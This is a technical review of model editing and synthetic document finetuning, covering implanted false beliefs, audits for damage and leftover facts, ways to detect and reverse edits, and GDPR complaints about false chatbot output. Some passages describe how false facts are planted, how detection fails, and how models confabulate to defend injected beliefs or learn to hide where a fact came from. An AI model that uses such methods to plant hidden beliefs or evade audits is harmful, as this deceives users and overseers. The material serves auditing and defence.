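| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The Syrian government crushed an uprising in December 2024 |
| Event before the data ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
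| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The claim about cakes counts as egregious. For comparison, the researchers put each fact in a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's question. They had Claude write 20 persuasive versions and used the best. They also tried AlphaEdit, which rewrites facts directly in the weights. Because AlphaEdit needs short statements, they broke each universe context into single-sentence claims.

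To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks in which the fact matters but isn't mentioned. For the false account of cake baking, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe a commercial bakery's temperature-related safety rules, or estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers excluded answers that didn't clearly fit either.

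Prompted and SDF models generally used the false facts in these tasks, although less reliably when the fact was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't. Part of the problem was that a short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding that information attaches the edit to a long phrase that may never appear again. Making many differently worded edits for each claim didn't help. The result shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a whole story, which is harder than changing one person's employer.

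### Beliefs under challenge

A model can use a fact just because the prompt told it to. To test how robust the implanted beliefs were, Slocum and colleagues warned each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and told it to answer from common sense. They also asked models to find the error in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

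Beliefs implanted by prompting often did not last. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit both answered that voters had rejected the amendment. The SDF model repeated the false result, including the percentages.

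SDF beliefs survived most of these challenges unless the beliefs were egregiously false. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as the error in someone else's text. How easily a belief takes hold depends on how likely the model found it beforehand. For most of the later scores, the probability the original model gave the false answer in a multiple-choice question explained roughly 60% of the variation. A change of employer should be among the easier facts to implant, since it contradicts old records but nothing basic about the world.

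More reasoning didn't undo the beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, and prompted it to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, its reasoning included the common recommendation to bake cakes at 350°F but still ended with 450°F. Models switched positions while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little practice in questioning their beliefs, so future models might do better.

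Documents were more persuasive than arguments. When a web search returned a detailed account of the truth, SDF models often gave up the false belief. An unedited model that found a detailed false account shifted about as much toward the falsehood, so the effect mostly reflects a general tendency to trust retrieved text. An assistant trained to believe that Ada works for Marevo could go back to believing she works for Soliane after opening an old staff page.

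Højmark and Scheurer (2026) had more trouble getting models to use an implanted fact. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes their experience at the safety organisation Apollo Research, mainly with the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Their models could often recall a fact when asked but ignored it in the tasks where it should have mattered. Leaving out the tag and the web pages made the models more likely to use the fact, as did writing documents closer to the task. For example, if a model has to revise TypeScript code, documents about European rules for TypeScript services should work better than documents about what regulators generally prefer.

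They don't report scores for these changes, but their experience suggests that the generality Slocum and colleagues found depends partly on the model and on how closely the documents resemble the task. The tag and web pages keep the fact out of unrelated answers, but they can also keep it out of relevant ones.

### What truth probes detect

Slocum and colleagues also looked for the beliefs in the model's activations with a truth probe, which classifies statements as true or false. They trained the probe on Llama 3.3 70B's layer 35 activations at the end of each of 200 statements. These statements put things in the right or wrong category, such as calling a Colombian airline a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to statements about the implanted facts. If the model represents 450°F as the right temperature for cakes, the probe should classify "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false.

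After SDF, the probe's classifications flipped in this way for most facts outside the egregious group. But they also flipped for prompted models, which abandoned their beliefs when challenged. A probe classifying a statement as true is therefore weak evidence that the model believes it deeply.

A stricter test is whether the model's activations still differ between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they hadn't trained it on. They then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the one left out. They included the implanted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising synthetic training.

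This adversarial probe identified most of the false facts. It failed on all those about events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events. For the facts it failed on, the researchers found no linear difference between what the model had learned from the synthetic documents and what it knew from ordinary training.

Where the probe did succeed, it may have learned partly to recognise facts that the training documents presented as surprising, rather than facts the model disbelieved. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into features and found some for false statements, but also some for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or conventional. Their generated documents also used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text did.

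### Training one model to believe whatever the prompt states

SDF needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training a single Qwen3-8B model to believe any fact that appears inside a special tag in its system prompt. Each training example puts a fact in the tag, followed by a document that assumes the fact is true. The model learns to predict only the document. Over thousands of facts, it should learn the general rule of treating whatever is in the tag as its own knowledge.

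The original model often goes along with such a fact but says where it came from, which Sutradhar and Roger don't count as belief. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt in either the answer or the written reasoning. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 10 percentage points.

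On questions about consequences and numerical estimates, the model performed close to models trained with ordinary SDF for most kinds of fact. It did worse on practical tasks, where it cited the prompt more often, and on events after its training data ended. Its beliefs were also weaker when challenged. In one test with 80 facts, after a user said twice that reliable sources contradicted the false fact, the model still maintained it in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on a single fact with ordinary SDF maintained it more often.

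A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, didn't do better on the stricter measure. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it acted on about 90% of them, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt, and had mostly learned to follow the tag.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for acting on the fact without naming its source. The belief rate rose further, and on some tests it matched that of ordinary SDF. They warn that this training makes the belief rate harder to trust, because the model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. In one failed run, the belief rate reached 100% because the model wrote almost no reasoning and so had few places to mention the tag.

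### Reading signs of disbelief with a Jacobian lens

Because behaviour alone couldn't settle the question, Sutradhar and Roger also examined the activations with a Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words an activation in a middle layer would favour if it passed through to the output. For each layer l, it uses a matrix Jₗ that approximates how a small change in the activation hₗ affects the final one:

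scores for words = U · norm(Jₗ hₗ)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step and U is the matrix that turns its final activation into a score for every token. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens expressed falsity, such as "wrong", "mistaken" and their Chinese equivalents. These are the average counts at the end of the tag, just after the model has read the fact:

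| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | False, implanted in this model | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | False, implanted in another model | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model seems to represent a false fact as false, while the model trained on the tag represents it much like a true one. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model in case the original lens had stopped working after the training, but the results barely changed.

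However, some of the drop is unrelated to the tag. For false statements placed in the system prompt without a tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones, so the training apparently made the models less likely to register falsehood in system prompts generally. The count was also a weak predictor of which beliefs would last. After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to retain facts with a higher count, but there was no such relationship before it.

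### Tests on named people

Most of the facts in these experiments are general claims or public events, and few are about one person. Slocum and colleagues include one in which Dustin Johnson refuses $200 million out of loyalty to the PGA Tour. They group their results by plausibility, so their results provide little evidence about whether beliefs about people behave differently from beliefs about concrete or gravity.

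Sutradhar and Roger come closer to testing beliefs about particular entities. They used 25 false facts from RippleEdits, a benchmark of edits to facts about entities, such as that the Indian actor Akshay Kumar is a haiku poet and that the abolitionist Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. They also used 25 false claims from another public dataset. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was about 0.55 on these facts and about 0.78 on the ones generated for the study. After reinforcement learning, the rate was between 0.74 and 1.00 across three model families. Both public sets consist mostly of implausible claims about famous entities, so they are a poor test of ordinary corrections about little-known people.

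SDF can also lead a model to invent further details about a person. In the tag, Sutradhar and Roger falsely stated that Tom Hanks had retired from acting to run a pottery business in Maine. When asked about his upcoming films, the model replied that he had none, then named the business "Hanks Pottery" and placed it in the town of Waldoboro, though neither detail was in the prompt. For a real correction, a tester would need to check whether the model has the new fact right and what else it now says about the person.

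The names given to experts and witnesses in the generated documents can cause a related problem. Højmark and Scheurer found "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their training data. Many real people have that name, and a model trained on such text could associate it with things none of them did. To address this, Højmark and Scheurer told the generator which names to avoid and supplied random ones.

### Losing track of what is real

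Universe contexts often include invented people and companies, and training a model to treat them as real can affect entities that appear in none of the documents. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this reality drift. They took about 150 people, places, companies, AI systems and objects, some of them real, some from well-known fiction and some made up for the test. For each one, they asked whether it was real or fictional and measured how much probability the model gave to "real". They subtract the average for unreal entities from the average for real ones:

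separation = average P(real) for real entities − average P(real) for made-up entities

A model that always tells real things from fictional ones scores 100 points. Qwen3-14B initially gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and gave 3% to Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*. After synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on documents unrelated to either, it gave them 55% and 53%.

Nutter and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from training on documents after a model has already become an assistant. When they put the documents before the assistant training instead, the model came to believe in the target entities and gave the made-up ones only 5 points more credit than a control model did. Repeating the assistant training after every change is expensive, so they propose a shortcut called grafting. They train on the documents starting from the base model, which has had no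 assistant training, and add the resulting change in weights, Δ, to the finished assistant:

θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ

The table gives the separation between real and made-up entities:

| Model and subject of the documents | Original | Ordinary SDF | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, the model's own behaviour | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the model's own behaviour | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
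| Qwen3-14B, false facts | 87.3 | 67.4 | 80.5 |

The first two rows come from documents that teach a model a habit, such as promoting itself. The last row, which averages five false claims, is closer to correcting a fact, and the loss there is smaller. Grafting implanted those claims a little less strongly than ordinary SDF, with a belief score of 82 compared with 93. The weaker belief doesn't explain grafting's advantage, because an earlier stage of the ordinary training had a similar belief score of 84 but a separation of only 60.3.

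Nutter and colleagues also used truth probes on Qwen3-14B after training it on the behaviour documents. The gap between real and made-up entities narrowed on this second measure too, but mostly because real entities looked less real. Their average fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. Both measures show the distinction weakening, but they differ in which group changes more.

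Sutradhar and Roger repeated the question about real and fictional entities on 25 Qwen3-8B models, each trained on one false fact. The average probability the models gave to an invented entity being real rose from 0.8% to 34.3%. For famous fictional entities it was only 6.3% after training, so the models mainly became worse at identifying unfamiliar names as invented. The model trained to believe the tag gave invented entities an 11.6% probability of being real.

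Starting each document with a tag, as Slocum and colleagues do, also reduces the drift. In the behaviour experiments on Qwen3-14B, the tag lowered the average probability for made-up entities from 58.8% to 27.7%, but it also weakened the trained behaviour. Combining the tag with grafting worked best, lowering the average to 9.7%. But grafting requires the base model's weights, which many developers don't release.

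## Checking an edited model for damage, leftover knowledge and signs of tampering

An auditor needs to check an edited model for damage, leftover knowledge and tampering. The model can answer "Marevo" when asked where Ada Keller works and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph. It may also still hold the old fact, or contain other edits that its users don't know about.

### Testing for damage

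The usual test for damage is specificity, which measures whether facts about similar entities have stayed the same. If the model has to write out its answers, the score means little without the unedited model's score for comparison. Park and Jo point out that a model that had not learned those facts before the edit will score badly whatever the edit did.

An edited model can score perfectly on a test for side effects and still be badly damaged. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to change the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft in GPT-2 XL. The edited model scored a perfect 1 for leaving unrelated facts alone, but its accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense on which guessing scores 50%, fell from 71% to 55%. After a different edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, the model scored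 0 on that measure but still got 71% on PIQA.

The measures of text quality that Meng and colleagues use didn't reveal that the model was broken either. Its text was only slightly more repetitive than the healthy model's and more closely resembled the reference articles.

Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity instead, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary human text. For a text of N tokens, it is

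perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. The unedited models scored between 37 and 68 on the researchers' test sentences, and the researchers count anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Fifty sentences are enough to detect a collapse, so a tester can run the check after every edit.

Perplexity detects collapse but can miss serious damage short of it. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 107 ordinary edits in a row to Llama 2 7B, the model's perplexity rose from 37 to 100, far below the threshold for collapse, but its score on Natural Questions, a factual question-answering test, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. The same edits made with ROME had little effect on either measure. A tester should therefore also run benchmarks, including one that requires written factual answers. After synthetic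 document finetuning, the tester should also check whether the model can still tell real entities from invented ones.

### Collapse after a single edit

Yang and colleagues used ROME to edit the facts in CounterFact one at a time, each in a fresh copy of the model. A single edit caused GPT-2 XL to collapse in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 7B in 21. Each count is less than 0.4% of the dataset, which helps explain why earlier evaluations, based on averages or samples, had missed these collapses. In the two GPT models, nearly all the edits that caused collapse concerned an entity with a common one-word name at the start of the prompt, as in "Minecraft, created by".

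Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, independently found the cause in ROME's code. ROME is supposed to identify an entity by a single key k, averaged over prompts with different random texts in front of the name. The code used k in some places, but in others it used a key u computed without any added text. The change to the weight matrix W was therefore

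Δ = (v − Wu)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀu)

For most entities, u and k are similar and the mistake does little harm. But GPT-2 XL and GPT-J represent the first token of a text very differently from later ones, perhaps partly because the first token can attend only to itself. If the entity's name is that first token, u is far from k and the denominator is close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused a collapse and 9.6 for others.

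The two-dimensional example from the derivation of ROME shows the effect. There, C⁻¹k was (0.25, 1) and the denominator was 1.25. If the key without added text is u = (1, −0.2), the denominator becomes 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, and the output for the commonly used direction (1, 0) moves by (10, 6) instead of (0.4, 0).

The fix is to use k everywhere. The table shows the highest perplexity that Yang and colleagues measured among the edits that had caused a collapse:

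| Model | Before editing | Original ROME | Corrected ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,084.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.2 | 10,574.8 | 33.2 |

The correction protects the model, but most of these edits then fail. Their efficacy was only 5% in GPT-2 XL, 19% in Llama 2 7B and 31% in GPT-J, because a prompt that starts with the name still produces the unusual key. Putting random text in front of the prompt raised efficacy to at least 91%, but success on reworded prompts stayed between 17% and 33%.

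Llama 3 and Mistral avoid the problem because they add a special token to the start of every input, so an entity's name never comes first. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed too. Llama 2 also adds one, but it still collapsed in 21 cases, all involving names that end in a full stop, like "Call Cobbs, Jr." The correction prevents these collapses as well, but Yang and colleagues did not find out why such names cause them.

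### Forgetting over many edits

Damage can also build up over many edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one fact at a time and kept retesting the earlier edits. With ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, but the model slowly lost earlier ones and got worse at other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit caused the model to lose almost all the earlier edits, fail the other tasks and stop responding reliably to new edits.

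The edits that triggered the sudden collapse also disabled a model with no previous edits, as would be expected from the mistake in the code. With the corrected code, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J without a sudden collapse. Efficacy was 97.9%, compared with 62.4% for the original code. But the gradual damage remained. Specificity was 59.5% after the 5,000 edits in sequence, compared with 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model.

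MEMIT lasted longer in GPT-J. Sudden forgetting began after about 1,400 edits, and it lost roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME. The edit that finally disabled the model did no such harm when it was made first, so no single edit was responsible here. The researchers suggest that the edited layers had drifted so far from their original weights that the rest of the model could no longer use their output.

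Later work has described this drift more precisely and found ways to limit it. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found that the edited matrix grows disproportionately large, so its layer contributes much more to the output. They made 10,000 edits without a loss on other tasks by stopping the optimisation of each edit early and limiting this growth. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the directions in which its weight matrices have their strongest effect, and that repeated edits disrupt these directions. They tested a method that protects these directions on up to 20,000 edits.

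*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) looked at methods that already keep working over long sequences of edits and found that they share a normalisation step. Removing the step caused immediate collapse. With it in place, early edits made later ones more stable.

Methods still differ enormously. *MEMOIR* (2025) compared its own method with four others on Llama 3, scoring each from 0 to 1:

| Method | Edited facts, 7,000 edits | Reworded questions, 7,000 edits | Unrelated facts, 7,000 edits | Edited facts, 15,000 edits | Reworded questions, 15,000 edits |
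|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| WISE | 0.59 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| MEMOIR | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

AlphaEdit did far better after 2,000 edits in its original tests, which used different facts and a more lenient score. WISE and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits in added components. This protects unrelated facts, but GRACE often fails to apply an edit when the question is reworded.

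*HiEdit* (2026) gives examples of AlphaEdit and other methods producing broken text or losing edits, especially the earliest ones, in sequences of up to 20,000 edits. A tester should therefore keep a list of every edit and retest the oldest as well as the newest. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over as many as 2 million edits, but it didn't evaluate the edited models more broadly at that scale.

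Many edits to the same entity may cause problems much sooner. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies this case, which would arise if someone corrected Ada's employer, job title and home in turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, the overall score of the paper's own method fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

Another option is to avoid long sequences of edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) finds that making all the edits in one batch preserves general abilities better than making them one after another. It proposes a sequential method that produces exactly the same weights at every step as a single batch would, so an owner could make corrections as they arrive without the extra loss of abilities. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains a model on stories that contain the new facts. It reports no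 loss on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and only a modest loss of earlier edits over five batches.

Most of these results come from the methods' own developers, and many come from models with about 8 billion parameters. A good score in a paper after 10,000 edits doesn't show that someone else's model will still work properly after its next 100 edits.

### Looking for the old fact

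An old fact that survives an edit isn't always a problem, since it may still be true of the past. It is a problem if the model gives a person's old job when asked about their current one, or if the model's owner wanted the fact removed altogether.

*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) treats deleting a fact as a defence against people who try to extract it. A tester can take the same approach by rephrasing the question in many ways and looking for the old answer in the model's intermediate layers.

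An edit can fail when the prompt is reworded. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli made edits as questions, then asked the model to complete a sentence about the same fact. It failed to give the new answer in about 70% of cases. For example, after an edit to the question "The date of birth of Martha Neumark is?", GPT-2 XL answered 1904 but continued "Martha Neumark was born on" with "April 15, 1869". This shows that the edit didn't carry over to the new wording, but not necessarily that an old fact had returned.

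Stronger evidence that old facts survive comes from Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They looked for a single set of weights that every ROME or MEMIT edit depends on. Using 3,000 edits, they trained a mask that sets a small share of an edited layer's weights to zero, between 4.5% and 15.3%. They then applied the same mask to 1,700 edits it hadn't been trained on. These are the results for the new edits:

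| Method and model | Old answer more probable than new one | Same top prediction as before the edit |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the old answer was more probable than the new one in at most about 7% of cases. The model itself must still have held most of the old facts, because one mask can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions it was never trained on. The new edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask might work less well on other relations.

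Holmov and colleagues also examined how an edit hides the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed towards the answer about 35 times as strongly as normal. Later attention layers then gave this signal too much weight, while later MLPs processed edited and original facts in much the same way. The mask removed the excess attention. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so ROME seems to depend on the excess attention.

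These results support the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that an edit outweighs the old fact rather than replacing it. Holmov and colleagues think this also explains why edits often fail to change related facts, but they didn't test that directly. They also didn't test AlphaEdit or methods such as MEND that train a second network to compute the weight changes.

Even if every attempt to recover the old fact fails, the fact may still be stored in layers that the edit didn't touch. Someone with the weights can try methods that the tester didn't.

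### Detecting an edit

People can also use editing to plant false information in a model and then share the model online. An auditor who has the original weights can compare them with those of the suspect model. Otherwise, the auditor has to look for signs of editing in the suspect model itself.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests whether a classifier can tell edited facts from facts learned in ordinary training. The auditor gives the model a prompt about a fact and records the activations at the last token, the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, or both. The classifier learns from 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The scores below are for both kinds of input together. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged facts that really are edits with the share of edits that the classifier catches. Each range covers two datasets, and guessing scores about 50%:

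| Editing method | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.7–98.0% | 92.7–96.6% |
| MEMIT | 77.9–88.7% | 74.2–74.5% |
| MEND | 59.4–81.4% | 53.6–72.5% |
| MALMEN | 62.0–76.0% | 67.7–70.4% |

ROME and MEMIT edits are easier to detect because they give the new answer an unusually high probability. MEND and MALMEN, which both use a second network, change the model's probabilities less distinctively.

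The auditor needs to know which editing method to look for and have a list of facts to check, but doesn't need to know any of the real edits in advance. A classifier trained on the auditor's own edits to the original GPT-2 XL worked about as well on a version that had been trained further.

Checking a long list of facts for edits produces many false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 97% of edits and wrongly flags 1.5% of unedited facts. If ten facts in a list of 10,000 were edited, it will flag about ten edits and 150 unedited facts.

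### Tracing and reversing an edit

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assume that the auditor has the edited model's weights but not the original weights or any information about the edited fact.

To trace an edit, they train part of the model to name the new attribute when they insert an edited weight matrix, with no question in the prompt. The training uses 600 matrices that they edited themselves. To reverse an edit, they break the edited matrix W′ into components ordered by strength, a technique called singular value decomposition, and remove the k strongest:

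W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

A ROME edit adds a single strong component to the matrix, so it tends to end up among the first few terms. The last column below shows how often the model's next token then matched what it would have been before the edit, using the best k for each model:

| Method and model | New attribute identified | Original output restored |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
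| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% |

An auditor wouldn't know the best k, but this hardly matters for ROME, because removing 15 components comes within about 1.5 points of the best result in all four models. After this removal, the edited Llama 3 also performed about the same on six language tasks as it had before. AlphaEdit spreads its changes over much weaker components, so the best results required removing 475 of them in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3.

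Reversing an edit removes the new answer more reliably than it restores the old one. In GPT-J, about 2% of the edited answers remained after reversal, but the original output returned in only 80% of cases. Inexact matches were sometimes close, such as GPT-2 XL's output of "footballer" instead of "soccer player" for David Beckham. In Qwen2.5-7B, about a quarter of the edited answers remained, including Nissan as the creator of the BMW 5 Series.

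Tracing also identifies only part of the edited fact. For an edit to Ada's employer, it could produce "Marevo" but not Ada's name. A separate classifier predicts which of 30 relations was edited, and it was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3. An auditor who learned that someone's employer had been changed to Marevo would still have to find out who that person was, perhaps by running the classifier from *Has this Fact been Edited?* on a list of likely people.

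The same decomposition can help show whether anyone has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 components and counted how many different continuations the model produced for the same ordinary text. In GPT-J, the average was 2.46 for edited matrices and 1.37 for unedited ones. The averages were closer in Llama 3, at 1.84 and 1.36.

A clean result from these tools doesn't rule out tampering. Someone could use AlphaEdit, which defeats the tracing method, or ordinary fine-tuning, which neither study tested. Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents may be even harder to find, since the probe that Slocum and colleagues trained to detect them missed most of the plausible ones. Tampering with a model's activations leaves its weights unchanged, so checking the weights won't reveal it. The model's written reasoning may not reveal it either, since Ou (2026) found in *Reasoning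 Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* that reasoning models will defend injected beliefs.

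## Handling a request to correct a fact about a real person

Someone who finds that a chatbot says something false about them has to ask the provider to correct it, because they can't edit the model themselves. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that request legal force. Lawyers and regulators disagree about how far the duty to correct false information applies to a model's weights, and the two best-known complaints were still undecided as of late 2026.

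### What the law requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires whoever controls personal data to keep it accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data about them and to information about its sources. Article 16 gives them the right to have errors corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased under certain conditions.

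These rules suit a database, where a clerk can correct Ada Keller's employer in a staff record by changing one cell, and everyone who looks her up afterwards sees the new firm. A language model has no such cell, so people dispute whether its weights contain personal data. If they don't, these rights apply only to what goes into the model and what comes out.

Hamburg's data protection authority took this position in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It argued that a model breaks a name such as "Mia Müller" into fragments ("M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller") and stores only how the fragments relate to one another. The EU's highest court has held that a vehicle identification number can be personal data because it leads to a particular owner. The authority saw no such link in the fragments or in the numbers that relate them. Researchers had extracted personal details from models, but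 the authority doubted that this showed the models store personal data, because the law considers only means of identification that are legal and don't take disproportionate effort.

In the authority's example, someone types their name into a company's chatbot and gets false information. Even on this view, they can require the company to correct the output or, where the conditions are met, erase it, though they can't require a change to the model.

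The technical part of the argument is hard to reconcile with what researchers have found inside models. A model can retrieve a famous person's occupation from the name alone, so its weights must hold that information in some form. Whether the information is legally personal data is a separate question. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue that it is if the model has memorised data about people. The data protection lawyer Paulina Jo Pesch agrees in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025), a German-language submission to the federal regulator. She also disputes that extracting the data takes much effort, since chatbot users can sometimes extract it with a prompt as simple as "Who is…".

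Varytimidou reports that the European Data Protection Board, through which national authorities coordinate, told them in its Opinion 28/2024 to decide the question case by case. The Board also said that models trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, authorities should assess, among other things, how likely it is that someone could extract the data. Lölfing counted 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the opinion and expects authorities to reach different conclusions.

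Hamburg seems to have changed its position since. In *AI hot mess*, Pesch reports that the head of the authority abandoned the 2024 position at a court hearing in Cologne in May 2025. Her account relies on two people who attended, one of them on the plaintiff's side, and the official minutes record only that he made a statement. Five days later, the authority wrote in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that a model absorbs its training data irrevocably and that current technology can't remove the data's influence.

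There is also a dispute about whether every false statement a model makes up about an identifiable person is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) say the answer depends on whether the statement appears to be fact or fiction. An invented criminal conviction presented as news would presumably count as personal data.

### The complaints against OpenAI

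The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb filed the first complaint with the Austrian authority in April 2024. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying correction wasn't possible. It said it could filter or block information on prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. noyb also complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the data it held on him or its sources.

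The Austrian authority first tried to get the two sides to settle. In June 2024, OpenAI replied to Schrems's request for access, but the reply was apparently still incomplete, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In September, the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone to handle, and by January 2025 it had reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists the case as pending two years and five months after filing.

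Noyb (2025) filed the second complaint with the Norwegian authority in March 2025, over a much more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The false story included his real home town and the correct number of sons. When he complained to OpenAI, he got what noyb calls a template answer.

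By the time noyb filed, OpenAI had released a model that searches the web, and noyb concedes in the complaint that this may make the story less likely to come up again. It still wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary limit on the processing of his data and suggests a fine. noyb had argued that the decisions about the model are made in the United States and that Norway should handle the case, but the Irish commission had become the lead authority by the end of June 2025. noyb lists the case as pending one year and eight months after filing.

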